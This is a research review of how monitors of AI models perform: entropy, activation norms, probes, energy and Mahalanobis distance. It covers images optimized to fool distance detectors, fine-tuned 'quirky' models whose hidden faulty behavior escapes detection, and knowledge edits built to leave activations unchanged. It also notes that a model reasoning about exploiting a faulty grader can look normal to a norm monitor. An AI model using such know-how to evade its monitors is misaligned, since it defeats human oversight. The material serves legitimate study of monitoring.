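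*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions and tried to detect their wrong answers. A simple metric, the average probability of the answer's tokens, did this better than a learned probe in five of the seven models, including all those with at least 410 million weights.

| Source | What the monitor should detect | Probe AUC | Output metric AUC |
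|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | A wrong earlier step | above 0.98 | 0.50 (peak entropy) |
| *Confidence Without Cause* | Sensitivity to an irrelevant detail | 0.760 | 0.727 (fitted entropy) |
| Roy and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | A wrong trivia answer | 0.671 | 0.752 (token probability) |

The differences make sense given what each monitor detects. A model can copy a wrong intermediate number into its next calculation with no uncertainty about the next token, so entropy need not rise. Whether a trivia answer is right depends much more directly on the model's confidence. The probe of Roy and colleagues still has the advantage that it can run before the model produces any output.

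A high AUC for one property doesn't mean a probe can predict another. When Goel and colleagues used their probe to predict whether the final answer would be wrong, its performance fell to near chance, because models sometimes recover from a corrupted step and the probe responds to the corruption whether or not they do. Probes and output metrics can complement each other. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), adding a probe to a set of confidence measures raised the AUC for predicting correct answers from 0.915 to 0.934.

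### What entropy can tell an engineer

Entropy works better when engineers summarize it well and don't use it to judge single answers. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) records the entropy at every token of a response, using only the 20 most likely tokens because commercial services often provide no more. It then compares summaries of this record on math and science problems. No single summary was reliably best. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the highest entropy in a response separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.92 for Qwen3-4B but only 0.54 for the larger Qwen3-8B. For Phi-3.5-mini, the 10th percentile of the entropies reached an AUC of 0.82 on MATH and 0.71 on the easier GSM8K problems.

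They therefore describe each response with 17 numbers: the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the entropy, five percentiles, two measures of shape, the sum over all tokens, and six related measures based on token probabilities. A classifier trained on some or all of these numbers estimates the chance that a response is correct. The average of these estimates over a benchmark is the predicted accuracy.

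When trained on two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, the classifier often predicted accuracy on the other eight well. For Phi-3.5-mini, the predictions were off by 3 percentage points on average, and for eight of nine models the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was at least 0.90. The worst average error was 15 points. These results hold even where the classifier can barely tell whether a single answer is right, because errors in both directions cancel in the average. But because the estimate is an average, a rare change in behavior would hardly move it.

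Across all the choices of training benchmarks, the classifier that combines many summaries had a median error of 13 points, compared with 8 for an older method that puts a threshold on the maximum entropy. The classifier's main advantage is that it can also learn from graded scores, where no answer is simply right or wrong. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tried this on real chat requests in 11 categories, with another model grading the responses. The predicted category scores followed the grader's closely in four of nine models, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.91. In the other five the relationship was weak or absent, and nobody knows why the models differ. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro also warn that a new prompt style or sampling temperature can shift entropy without changing quality, so engineers would have to retrain the classifier whenever these settings change.

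### What the norm can tell an engineer

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the best case for the norm in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. In each layer, they pick out the features that are much more active when a model reasons step by step than when it answers at once, and treat the strength of these features as a measure of reasoning effort.

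If the feature directions $d_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and $h = \sum_i z_i d_i$, then

$$\|h\|_2^2 = \sum_i z_i^2$$

So when reasoning features switch on and the others don't change, the norm must grow. Real features are only roughly perpendicular and the reconstruction is imperfect, so Zhang and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result, with upper and lower bounds.

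Across the layers of four models, the norm's rank correlation with the strength of reasoning features was between 0.84 and 0.88. Some of that agreement probably comes from depth alone, because norms and reasoning features both rise sharply in the last quarter of the layers. Entropy at each layer has a correlation of −0.62 to −0.72 with the same features, as expected of a quantity that falls with depth. Comparisons within a layer are more convincing. In the Qwen3 models shown, norms were higher during step-by-step reasoning than during direct answers. An intervention also supports the link between norms and reasoning, since shrinking high-norm states in the late layers to a tenth of their size damaged performance much more than shrinking the same proportion of randomly chosen states.

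Zhang and colleagues also use the norm to choose among candidate responses, picking the one with the highest total norm across all tokens and the later layers. The chosen responses did better than the average candidate. But the score is a sum of positive numbers, so longer responses tend to score higher.

None of this contradicts Carmichael's result, because the norm can follow how hard a model is working and still be almost no help in identifying which predictions will be bad. The equation adds up the squared strengths of all features, so the norm doesn't show which ones were active. A model that reasons about how to exploit a faulty grader could have the same norm as one that reasons about the problem. Zhang and colleagues describe the norm as a measure of intensity rather than correctness. They also found that a norm that counts as high on GSM8K may count as low on GPQA, a set of graduate-level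 science questions, so a fixed normal band would mostly reflect which kind of question people are asking.

### Matching examples on thirteen statistics

A probe that succeeds only because two groups of examples differ in norm or entropy should fail once those differences are removed. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) ran this test in *Fresh in Memory* on probes that identify at what point a model learned something.

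They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages on questions about 16,000 famous people, replacing the names with random strings so that the model couldn't use what it already knew about them. Each stage covered different people in the same format. Afterwards, a linear probe could distinguish strings used in the first stage from those used in the last with over 90% accuracy, including strings it hadn't been trained on. When the model was instead trained on all the data mixed together in one stage, the probe's accuracy was 50%, which is chance.

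The matching test had two stages and used 13 statistics. Six described the activations: the norm, the largest entry and the first four moments, which capture the mean, spread, asymmetry and kurtosis of the entries. Alvi and colleagues compute a similar list for each layer. The other seven described the logits and included the entropy and the logarithm of the summed exponentials, which is the energy score with its sign reversed.

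Krasheninnikov and colleagues divided the range of each of the six activation statistics into bins, so that every example fell into one cell of a six-dimensional grid. They then discarded examples until each cell held the same number from both stages. A probe trained on the remaining examples can't use the six statistics, alone or combined, to tell the stages apart, except through small differences within a cell. Because any probe performs worse when trained on fewer examples, they compared the result with probes trained on random subsets of the same size.

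At eight of the last ten token positions, matching lowered probe accuracy no more than random removal did. Matching on the seven logit statistics had a stronger effect, but only at the same two remaining positions. At one position, a probe still reached about 70% accuracy even though the two stages had identical distributions of norms. Accounting for measures based on 20 sampled continuations of each text lowered accuracy by several more percentage points at most positions, so the model's uncertainty explains part of the signal, but far from all of it.

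They matched the two groups of statistics separately rather than all 13 at once, so a combination of activation and logit statistics might explain more. The models were also small, and the data was artificial. Even so, this is the most direct evidence here that a set of simple statistics can match between two groups of inputs while the activations differ along one learned direction.

### Readability that ordinary training erased

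The information a probe can read also changes during training. Carmichael measured this in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers trained every size on the same text in the same order and published intermediate versions. The 1B and 1.4B models both have activation vectors of length 2,048. The 1B model has 16 layers with 8 attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) per layer, and the 1.4B model has 24 layers with 16 heads per layer. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

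| Training step | 1B perplexity | 1B partial correlation | 1.4B perplexity | 1.4B partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,425 | 0.315 | 1,661 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 139 | 0.303 | 136 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 27.8 | 0.134 | 25.4 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 25.1 | 0.252 | 22.5 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 22.9 | 0.257 | 20.6 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 20.4 | 0.206 | 18.4 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 | 20.6 | 0.246 | 18.4 | 0.106 |

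Both models start with a readable signal and nearly lose it around step 16,000. The signal recovers in the 1B model but ends at a third of its early value in the 1.4B model, even though the larger model has become the better predictor of text. The training objective didn't reward hiding anything, and no monitor was involved. Carmichael trained new probes at every checkpoint and searched for the best layer each time, so the drop doesn't come from an outdated probe. A probe with an extra layer recovered only a little more of the signal from the finished model.

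The decline was uneven. At step 64,000, the 1.4B model had returned to 0.214, about the level of the healthy models, before it fell again. A team that tested its monitor on that version could not have told from the loss that the signal was about to disappear.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* claims more in its title than its evidence supports. In the Pythia family, all three training runs with 24 layers and 16 heads ended with scores between 0.100 and 0.106, while the six other configurations ended between 0.208 and 0.382. But no other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so it isn't clear which of the two matters, if either does. Outside Pythia, the training recipe seems to matter as much as the model's shape. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same number of layers and heads and vectors of the same length, but Llama scored 0.093 and Mistral 0.313.

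Lighter training afterwards changed less. In five sizes of Qwen2.5 and in Mistral 7B, the instruction-tuned version scored between 0.009 lower and 0.097 higher than the original. The record of training order also persisted in the experiments of Krasheninnikov and colleagues. They continued training for 30 passes over the data from all six stages in mixed order, so nothing in the training favored keeping the stages distinct, and new probes could still distinguish the first stage from the last with about 63% accuracy. They suggest that training puts no pressure on a model to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with it. But Pythia 1.4B lost its signal even though no one has identified any such pressure, so the lack of a known pressure to remove information is a poor guide to whether the information will stay readable.

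## Energy and distance scores as anomaly detectors

Energy and Mahalanobis distance are both meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. Energy depends only on the logits, as does confidence (the highest output probability), while Mahalanobis distance depends on the activations. The activations can therefore change a great deal without changing energy or confidence. A distance score can often detect such a change, though much less reliably once someone has optimized against it.

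### What the output layer discards

The last layer of an image classifier turns a vector of features $h$ into logits:

$$z = Wh + b$$

With $d$ features and $C$ classes, the matrix $W$ has $C$ rows and $d$ columns. If a vector $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, adding any multiple of it to $h$ leaves every logit unchanged. These vectors form the null space of $W$, which has at least $d - C$ dimensions. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 features. When it is trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the null space has at least 502 dimensions. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where 2,048 features and 1,000 classes produce a null space of at least 1,048 dimensions.

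Suppose a classifier has three features and two classes, and its logits are the first two features. The feature vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 9) then have the same logits, the same probabilities and the same energy, −3.13, but their norms are 3.16 and 9.54. *GEODE* (2026) makes the general point that null-space features do not affect any score derived from the logits but do contribute to the norm, which feature-based scores can use.

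Confidence and entropy miss at least one more direction than the formula $d - C$ suggests. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the probabilities depend on only nine differences between the ten logits. At least 503 of the 512 directions therefore leave confidence and entropy unchanged. Zöngür and colleagues found that in many networks the output layer barely responds to the extra direction anyway, probably because the training loss doesn't depend on it.

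These directions are free in a stronger sense than those in the general dimension count. A feature vector can move any distance along them without changing any score based on logits, so monitoring ten such scores is no better here than monitoring one. The classifier's answer stays constant too. The danger is that the input can become quite different without changing the answer or the energy.

### A bound for directions that almost vanish

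*Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data) states the exact result formally: energy is invariant to any change within the null space. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, extend it to directions that the output layer reduces without erasing. They define a class subspace, made up of the directions in which normal features vary most, usually about one fewer than the number of classes. Their proposition needs three conditions:

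- Outside the class subspace, features are small, with an average squared length of at most $\tau^2$.
- Inside it, the features of unfamiliar inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of those of normal inputs.
- The output layer multiplies the length of any vector outside the subspace by at most $\eta$.

The scores $S$ of normal and unfamiliar inputs then satisfy

$$W_1(S_{\text{normal}}, S_{\text{unfamiliar}}) \le \|W\|\,\varepsilon + L\,\eta\,\tau$$

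The left side is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in scores that would turn one group's distribution into the other's. $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. $L$ is at most 1 for energy and 2 for confidence.

The proof splits the difference between two feature vectors into a part inside the class subspace and a part outside it. The first part changes the logits by at most $\|W\|\varepsilon$. The output layer shrinks the second by the factor $\eta$. Energy can't change by more than the logits do, because its gradient is the negative of the probability vector, whose length is at most 1. In the appendix, the second part is $\eta$ times the sum of the limits for normal and unfamiliar inputs, so if both limits are $\tau$, the last term should be twice as large. This hardly matters when $\eta$ is close to zero.

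The result depends mostly on the second condition, which assumes that unfamiliar inputs already resemble normal ones in the directions the classifier uses. When they don't, the bound is too loose to be informative. Yang, Kar and colleagues present the result as a way to diagnose failures and don't claim that the bound is tight.

Their measurements suggest that ordinary training often creates the right conditions. They trained ResNet-50 on eight datasets, each with a single kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides, and measured the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. For six of the datasets, it was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, even though the network has 2,048 features. The satellite network had seven classes and an effective rank of 8.1. The network trained on photographs of rocks, which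 vary much more within a class, had five classes and an effective rank of 308.

They attribute the collapse to the loss. A property that all training images share, such as the type of sensor, doesn't help separate the classes, so the loss doesn't reward the network for representing it. When they fine-tuned DINOv2, a network pretrained on a broad range of images, the effective rank also fell and detection errors tended to rise. Training can therefore weaken a monitor even when the loss doesn't include it.

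Zöngür and colleagues describe the unused directions differently. They argue that because the loss has no gradient along these directions, the features there still resemble those of a randomly initialized network and still reflect the input. The two accounts can both be true if the outcome depends on the data. Their example is ImageNet, whose classes span many kinds of scene, whereas the collapse is most severe in narrow datasets.

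### Why the count fails for language models

The formula $d - C$ gives no free directions for a language model. GPT-2 turns a final vector of 768 activations into 50,257 logits, and a matrix with so many more rows than columns normally has no null space beyond the zero vector. Any change to the final vector then changes at least one logit. Energy is a single number, so small steps in 767 directions keep it constant. These steps change the probabilities, so the next token can change while energy stays the same.

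GPT-2's output matrix, called the unembedding, has an approximate null space. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) ranks the 768 directions of the model's final vector by how strongly this matrix amplifies them. The amplification drops sharply to almost zero around the 755th direction, so about a dozen directions have hardly any direct effect on the logits. Some neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

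A large component in the nearly erased directions still affects the output because the model divides the final vector by its overall size before the unembedding. The larger divisor shrinks all the other components, which moves the logits closer together and raises the entropy. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) supports this account, since removing the information along some of these directions changed the output entropy much more than removing it along random ones.

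So entropy and energy can respond to directions that look irrelevant from the unembedding alone. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that such directions also matter for the predictions themselves. An engineer therefore can't assume that a language model's least amplified directions are safe to ignore, even though the exact null space of a classifier has no effect on its answers.

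### Images that keep their label

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested how the scores perform when the input has changed almost beyond recognition, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Borji changed images until they were far from the originals, while the classifier kept its correct label with a confidence of about 1.0. Five people in a pilot study recognized 85% of the clean images and 8% of the most heavily altered ones. A second network of a different design, which was not used to make the images, still recognized about 49%.

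Each detector used a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean images. The confidence and energy detectors flagged none of the altered images at any of the five sizes of change. Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them, even those with the smallest change, which were still easy to recognize. It had earlier flagged only 70% of real unfamiliar images, which were photographs of house numbers.

The confidence result was almost inevitable, since the images had to keep their label and did so with near-certainty. The 0% alarm rate is still informative because it is lower than the 5% rate for clean images. By these two scores, the altered images looked more normal than clean ones. Each band had only one limit, and the altered images' scores had moved away from it.

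Borji then optimized the images against Mahalanobis distance as well. The detection rate fell from 100% to 0%, while at least 99% of the images kept their label and the changes stayed as large as before. The rate for a held-out detector, fitted to separate data, also fell to 0%. This second result is more worrying for engineers who might hope to keep one detector in reserve as an independent check, because two distance scores that estimate the same averages and covariances from similar data are nearly identical.

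Variations of the distance did no better. Detection fell to 0% for every detector based on averages and covariances, whether it used one layer or two. One had seemed to keep working, but only because Borji had initially set its threshold on the same data used to fit it. With that threshold, it falsely flagged 77% of new clean images. A detector based on the nearest training examples never flagged the altered images in the first place.

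How well Mahalanobis distance worked before anyone optimized against it also depended on the network. On the larger ResNet-152, with images from ten ImageNet classes, it again detected nearly everything. On a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, it detected only 43% to 50%. In all these tests, Borji changed the inputs but not the trained network. The tests therefore measure how well a distance score withstands optimization pressure in general, but they don't show how often training a network would exert that pressure.

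*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes how earlier image detectors failed in the same way. The paper's own experiments tested 16 detectors on a milder case, using images altered to fool the classifier but not optimized against the detectors. For one type of alteration, with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.9995 and energy had an AUC of 0.001.

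An AUC of 0.001 means that energy separated the two groups almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Nearly every altered image had a lower energy than nearly every ordinary one, so a lower limit on the band would have caught them. A lower limit wouldn't have worked for alterations that make the smallest change needed to flip a label, where the AUC was 0.64 for energy and 0.49 for Mahalanobis distance.

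### Quirky language models

The image experiments kept the network fixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) instead fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that each carried a person's name. The models learned to answer correctly if the name was in Alice's group of 16 and to apply a faulty rule of thumb if it was in Bob's group of 16. The training had no term for any health metric and was not designed to teach the models to evade detection.

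Johnston and colleagues trained the detectors on normal activations, which came from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then tested the detectors on hard questions with the other 12 names from each group. An AUC of 0.5 means that a detector did no better than chance at distinguishing Bob-like questions from Alice-like ones. The table gives results for Mahalanobis distance, averaged over layers.

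| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Multiplication | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Populations of cities | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.81 | quirk not learned |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.55 | quirk not learned |

The detectors did well on arithmetic in both models. On other tasks, their results ranged from good to useless. The average over all tasks was 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. The local outlier factor, which checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbors, did slightly better, with 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama.

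The task data may explain some of the failures. In the population task, the correct answers were all "true" for the easy Alice-like questions and all "false" for the hard ones, so normal test questions may have looked unusual too. The failure on the sentiment task is harder to explain this way, because the models had clearly learned to treat the two groups of names differently, yet the distance score hardly reflected the difference.

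Even where Mahalanobis distance performs well, it probably measures, in part, how differently the model represents the two groups of names. It reached 0.88 for Mistral on modular addition, although the model never properly learned its quirk in that task, so the score must have responded to something other than a change in how the model answers. Across tasks, it also did slightly better on questions where the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer (0.83) than on those where it doesn't (0.79), which is the opposite of what a detector of bad answers would show.

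An earlier version of the experiment, which used only the names Alice and Bob, supports this reading. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, from the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, reports an average AUC of 0.95 for that version. Adding more names improved detection in only one task and often made it much worse.

### Why a distance can miss a learned difference

Detection depended largely on how far apart the two contexts' activations were. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the average Alice-like and Bob-like activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, so that the distance between the averages was less than a tenth of the typical spread. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* adds that the contexts were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. Llama was also somewhat less quirky, though it still showed the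 behavior.

Mahalanobis distance detects differences confined to a few directions poorly, because it adds up deviations in all directions. If normal activations have 4,096 entries and follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. Shifting the activations by five standard deviations along one direction adds 25 to that average, which is small compared with 91, so the AUC for telling shifted activations from normal ones is only about 0.58. A probe that reads the shifted direction would have an AUC above 0.999.

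Real activations aren't bell-shaped, and the quirks may involve many directions. Still, the calculation shows how fine-tuning can create a clear internal difference that barely changes a distance score, even if nothing in the training favors a low score.

Detection may improve if engineers give extra weight to the directions in which a batch of new inputs varies more than trusted data. Johnston and colleagues tried such a method, called quantum entropy, which raised the average AUC to 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. On Mistral's sentiment task, its AUC averaged 0.75 across individual layers and was 0.98 when they combined the layers. The method requires a batch that already contains unlabeled examples of the unwanted behavior, so it suits a team that wants to reduce a recurring problem but is of little use for catching the first serious case.

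Johnston and colleagues fitted all their detectors after fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the distances would have stayed within a range set using the original Mistral or Llama.

### Relative distances, combined scores and changes to training

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the average of all training data from the distance to the nearest class average, so oddities shared by all classes cancel out. In the ImageNet tests of Lorenz and colleagues, it raised the AUC from 0.49 to 0.65 for the smallest label-flipping changes but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.51 for images altered only in one small area. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified version on language models, found it clearly worse than the ordinary distance and dropped it.

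Combining scores helps only if they fail on different inputs. On the quirky models, three detectors mostly made the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the results of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of a count of sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted data.

Another group of detectors used attribution, an estimate of how much the answer would change if one part of the network were altered. Their results correlated at only 0.60 with those of Mahalanobis distance. On Mistral's sentence-implication task, an attribution detector scored 0.83 and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55, so the quirk had left traces that the distance missed. However, combining the two kinds of features brought no overall gain. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also found that attribution methods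 did not consistently outperform those that use activations alone.

For image classifiers, *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) combines more independent scores. It splits an image's features into a component along the predicted class's weight vector and a residual. Within a class, the residuals of normal images tend to point in a similar direction, so one score measures how well a new image's residual matches that direction. This score had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 with energy in the two cases examined.

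Over five combinations of network and dataset, the average AUC was 0.806 for energy, 0.745 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.813 for the residual score and 0.849 for the sum of energy and the residual score. A version of Mahalanobis distance that first rescales all features to the same length reached 0.836, so the sum has only a small advantage over the best single score. These tests used naturally unfamiliar images, so they don't show how well the sum would hold up against optimization.

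The remaining replies change the training. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) defines adversarial training as training a network on inputs that carry the most damaging change within a small, fixed limit. Borji found that this raised accuracy on slightly altered images from 0% to 45%, but it gave no protection against the large changes, and every image still kept its label. That isn't surprising, because adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its label when the input changes.

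Yang, Kar and colleagues instead tried to restore the directions that ordinary training suppresses. They also trained their network to predict a frozen DINOv2 model's features, with the part that separates the classes removed. They set each threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar images and measured how many normal images raised a false alarm.

| ResNet-50, average of eight datasets | Ordinary training | With the extra task |
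|---|---|---|
| Energy, images of another kind | 52.7% | 41.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, images of another kind | 25.6% | 13.9% |
| Energy, new classes of the same kind | 73.9% | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, new classes of the same kind | 70.1% | 59.1% |

Classification accuracy barely changed in four of the eight datasets, rose by 2.4 to 7.7 percentage points in three and fell by 4.1 points in one. The extra task cut false alarms for both scores, but when the new images were of the same kind as the training data, more than half of the normal images still raised an alarm. One set of features may not be enough, because Mahalanobis distance on the frozen DINOv2 model's features had a false alarm rate of 1.1% for images of another kind but 81.2% for new classes of the same kind.

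## Model edits designed to leave internal activations unchanged

The fine-tuning that produced the quirky models did not constrain their activations, so whether a distance score registered the change was largely up to chance. Knowledge editing, by contrast, changes a chosen fact in a language model while deliberately holding the model's other internal responses fixed. Developers use it to correct wrong or outdated facts without retraining, which makes it an open and benign test of how much behavior can change while activations stay constant.

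### Facts as pairs of vectors

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network. It turns the current activation into an intermediate vector $k$, multiplies that by a weight matrix $W$, and adds the result to the activation:

$$v = Wk$$

Editing methods treat $W$ as a lookup table that maps a key $k$ to a value $v$. When a model reads "The latest Olympic Game was held in", $k$ encodes the subject and the relation, and $v$ carries the information that leads to "Paris". In Llama 3 8B, a key has 14,336 dimensions and a value has 4,096.

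An editor first looks for the layers that matter most for the fact by adding noise to the activations and checking which layers bring back the right answer when their original activations are restored. Gradient descent then finds a value that would make the new answer probable. Finally, the editor changes $W$ to $W + \Delta$ so that the key produces the new value.

The difficulty is that $\Delta$ also acts on every other key. MEMIT, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2023, deals with this by minimizing two errors at once:

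$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the facts to change, and those of $V_1$ are their new values. $K_0$ holds the keys of facts to keep, and $V_0 = WK_0$ holds their present values. There is no complete list of the facts stored in a model, so editors usually estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts. The second error is only a penalty, so the best solution lets some of the old responses change to get the new ones right.

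### AlphaEdit's projection, step by step

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with a constraint that allows $\Delta$ to act only along directions orthogonal to the stored keys.

1. Compute $K_0K_0^\top$. $K_0$ has 100,000 columns, but this square matrix has only as many rows and columns as a key has entries. A vector $x$ is perpendicular to all the stored keys exactly when $K_0K_0^\top x = 0$, because $x^\top K_0K_0^\top x$ is the squared length of $K_0^\top x$.
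2. Find the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Each eigenvalue measures how much the stored keys use that direction. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice, so Fang and colleagues count every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused.
3. Collect the unused directions as the columns of a matrix $U$ and form $P = UU^\top$. Multiplying a vector by $P$ deletes everything except its components along the unused directions. If those directions really are unused, $PK_0 = 0$.
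4. Add $\Delta P$ to the weights instead of $\Delta$. The stored responses then stay as they were:

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta(PK_0) = WK_0 = V_0$$

The term that protected old facts is now zero, so the method drops it and chooses $\Delta$ by minimizing

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

The second term keeps the update small, and the third protects previously edited facts, whose keys are $K_p$. Since $P$ doesn't depend on the new facts, it can be computed once and reused for all later edits.

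Where the guarantee holds exactly, it is much stronger than keeping metrics within a normal band. If an input's keys, at every token and in every edited layer, are combinations of stored keys, the first edited layer adds the same vector as before, the next layer receives the same input, and so on to the output. Every activation is identical, so no health metric or probe can detect the edit on that input. The edit can be detected only on inputs whose keys use the free directions.

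### A 2 × 2 example

Take a weight matrix and one stored key:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \quad k_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad Wk_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

The stored key uses only the first coordinate, so $P$ keeps the second and deletes the first. The key to edit is $(1, 1)$. It currently produces $(3, 7)$ and should produce $(5, 6)$, a difference of $(2, -1)$. Its free part is $(0, 1)$, so the update has to put the whole difference into the second column:

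$$\Delta P = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}, \quad W + \Delta P = \begin{pmatrix}1&4\\3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

If we leave out the penalty on the edit's size, the new matrix still sends $(1, 0)$ to exactly $(1, 3)$ and sends $(1, 1)$ to exactly $(5, 6)$, as intended. But it also sends $(0, 1)$ to $(4, 3)$ instead of $(2, 4)$, because $(0, 1)$ was not among the stored keys that the edit protects.

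### What changed after 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts, such as "Lower Assam is in Romania." They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and recorded how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. They also recorded how often it still gave the true answer a higher probability for similar, unedited subjects. The last column is an entropy score for the word sequences in generated text, which drops when a model repeats itself.

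| Model | Version | New answer preferred | Similar facts intact | Text entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 7.9% | 89.5% | 635 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% | 437 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% | 622 |
| GPT-J | Original | 16.2% | 83.1% | 622 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6% | 63.6% | 546 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 75.5% | 619 |
| GPT2-XL | Original | 22.2% | 78.5% | 627 |
| | MEMIT | 94.7% | 60.5% | 477 |
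| | AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 66.4% | 598 |

AlphaEdit changed nearly all of the 2,000 facts, while the entropy score fell by about 2% in Llama 3 and by less than 1% in GPT-J. This score measures finished text, unlike the next-token entropy that most monitors use, but a team watching only this score would have seen little change. The text also stayed fluent. In one example, when prompted to explain how to reach Lower Assam, a model edited with AlphaEdit suggested flying to Bucharest, while one edited with MEMIT repeated "Romania" over and over.

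The scores in the column for similar facts are worse than they look, because a model that had lost all its knowledge would still prefer the true answer about half the time. The useful range therefore runs from 50% to the original score, and AlphaEdit lost more than half of it on Llama 3. The constraint protects what the Wikipedia sample covers, and the sample seems to cover the facts closest to an edit least well.

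Fang and colleagues also checked the activations directly, recording them for 1,000 factual prompts before and after the 2,000 edits. They reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data. They then measured how much the two distributions overlapped and how many of the new points fell within the range of the old ones, which is close to checking whether a metric has stayed in its normal range. Adding AlphaEdit's projection to older editing methods kept the shift small in all three models, whereas the distributions moved substantially without it.

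This is decent evidence that a coarse summary of the activations can stay normal through thousands of edits, but weak evidence that the activations themselves stayed the same. t-SNE mainly preserves which points are neighbors, and a two-dimensional map leaves out most of the information in thousands of dimensions.

In a further experiment, on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Fang and colleagues used activation norms, a health metric, to filter edits. They automatically excluded facts that produced abnormally high norms, because forcing those edits through could have destabilized the model. The remaining edits had ordinary norms because of this filter.

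### Why the constraint leaks

The weak point is the cutoff of 0.01. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^\top$ usually has no zero eigenvalues, so its true null space contains only the zero vector. This is unsurprising, because 100,000 keys in a 14,336-dimensional space will span all of it unless they are highly redundant. The keys therefore have small components along the directions AlphaEdit treats as unused, and every edit slightly disturbs the stored responses.

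Liu and colleagues measure the disturbance as

$$L = \|(W + \Delta)K_0 - V_0\|_F$$

where $\Delta$ is now the sum of all edits so far and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They call $L$ knowledge leakage.

The small example leaks too if we store a second, very short key, $(0, 0.05)$. The eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$ are now 1 and 0.0025. The second is below the cutoff, so $P$ and the edit stay the same. The response to the short key changes from $(0.1, 0.2)$ to $(0.2, 0.15)$, which gives a leakage of 0.11, half the length of the original response.

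If every ignored eigenvalue is below $\varepsilon$, then

$$L \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\|\Delta\|_F$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the leakage is at most a tenth of the total weight change. Because the cutoff limits leakage only in proportion to the weight change, total leakage can keep growing as edits add up.

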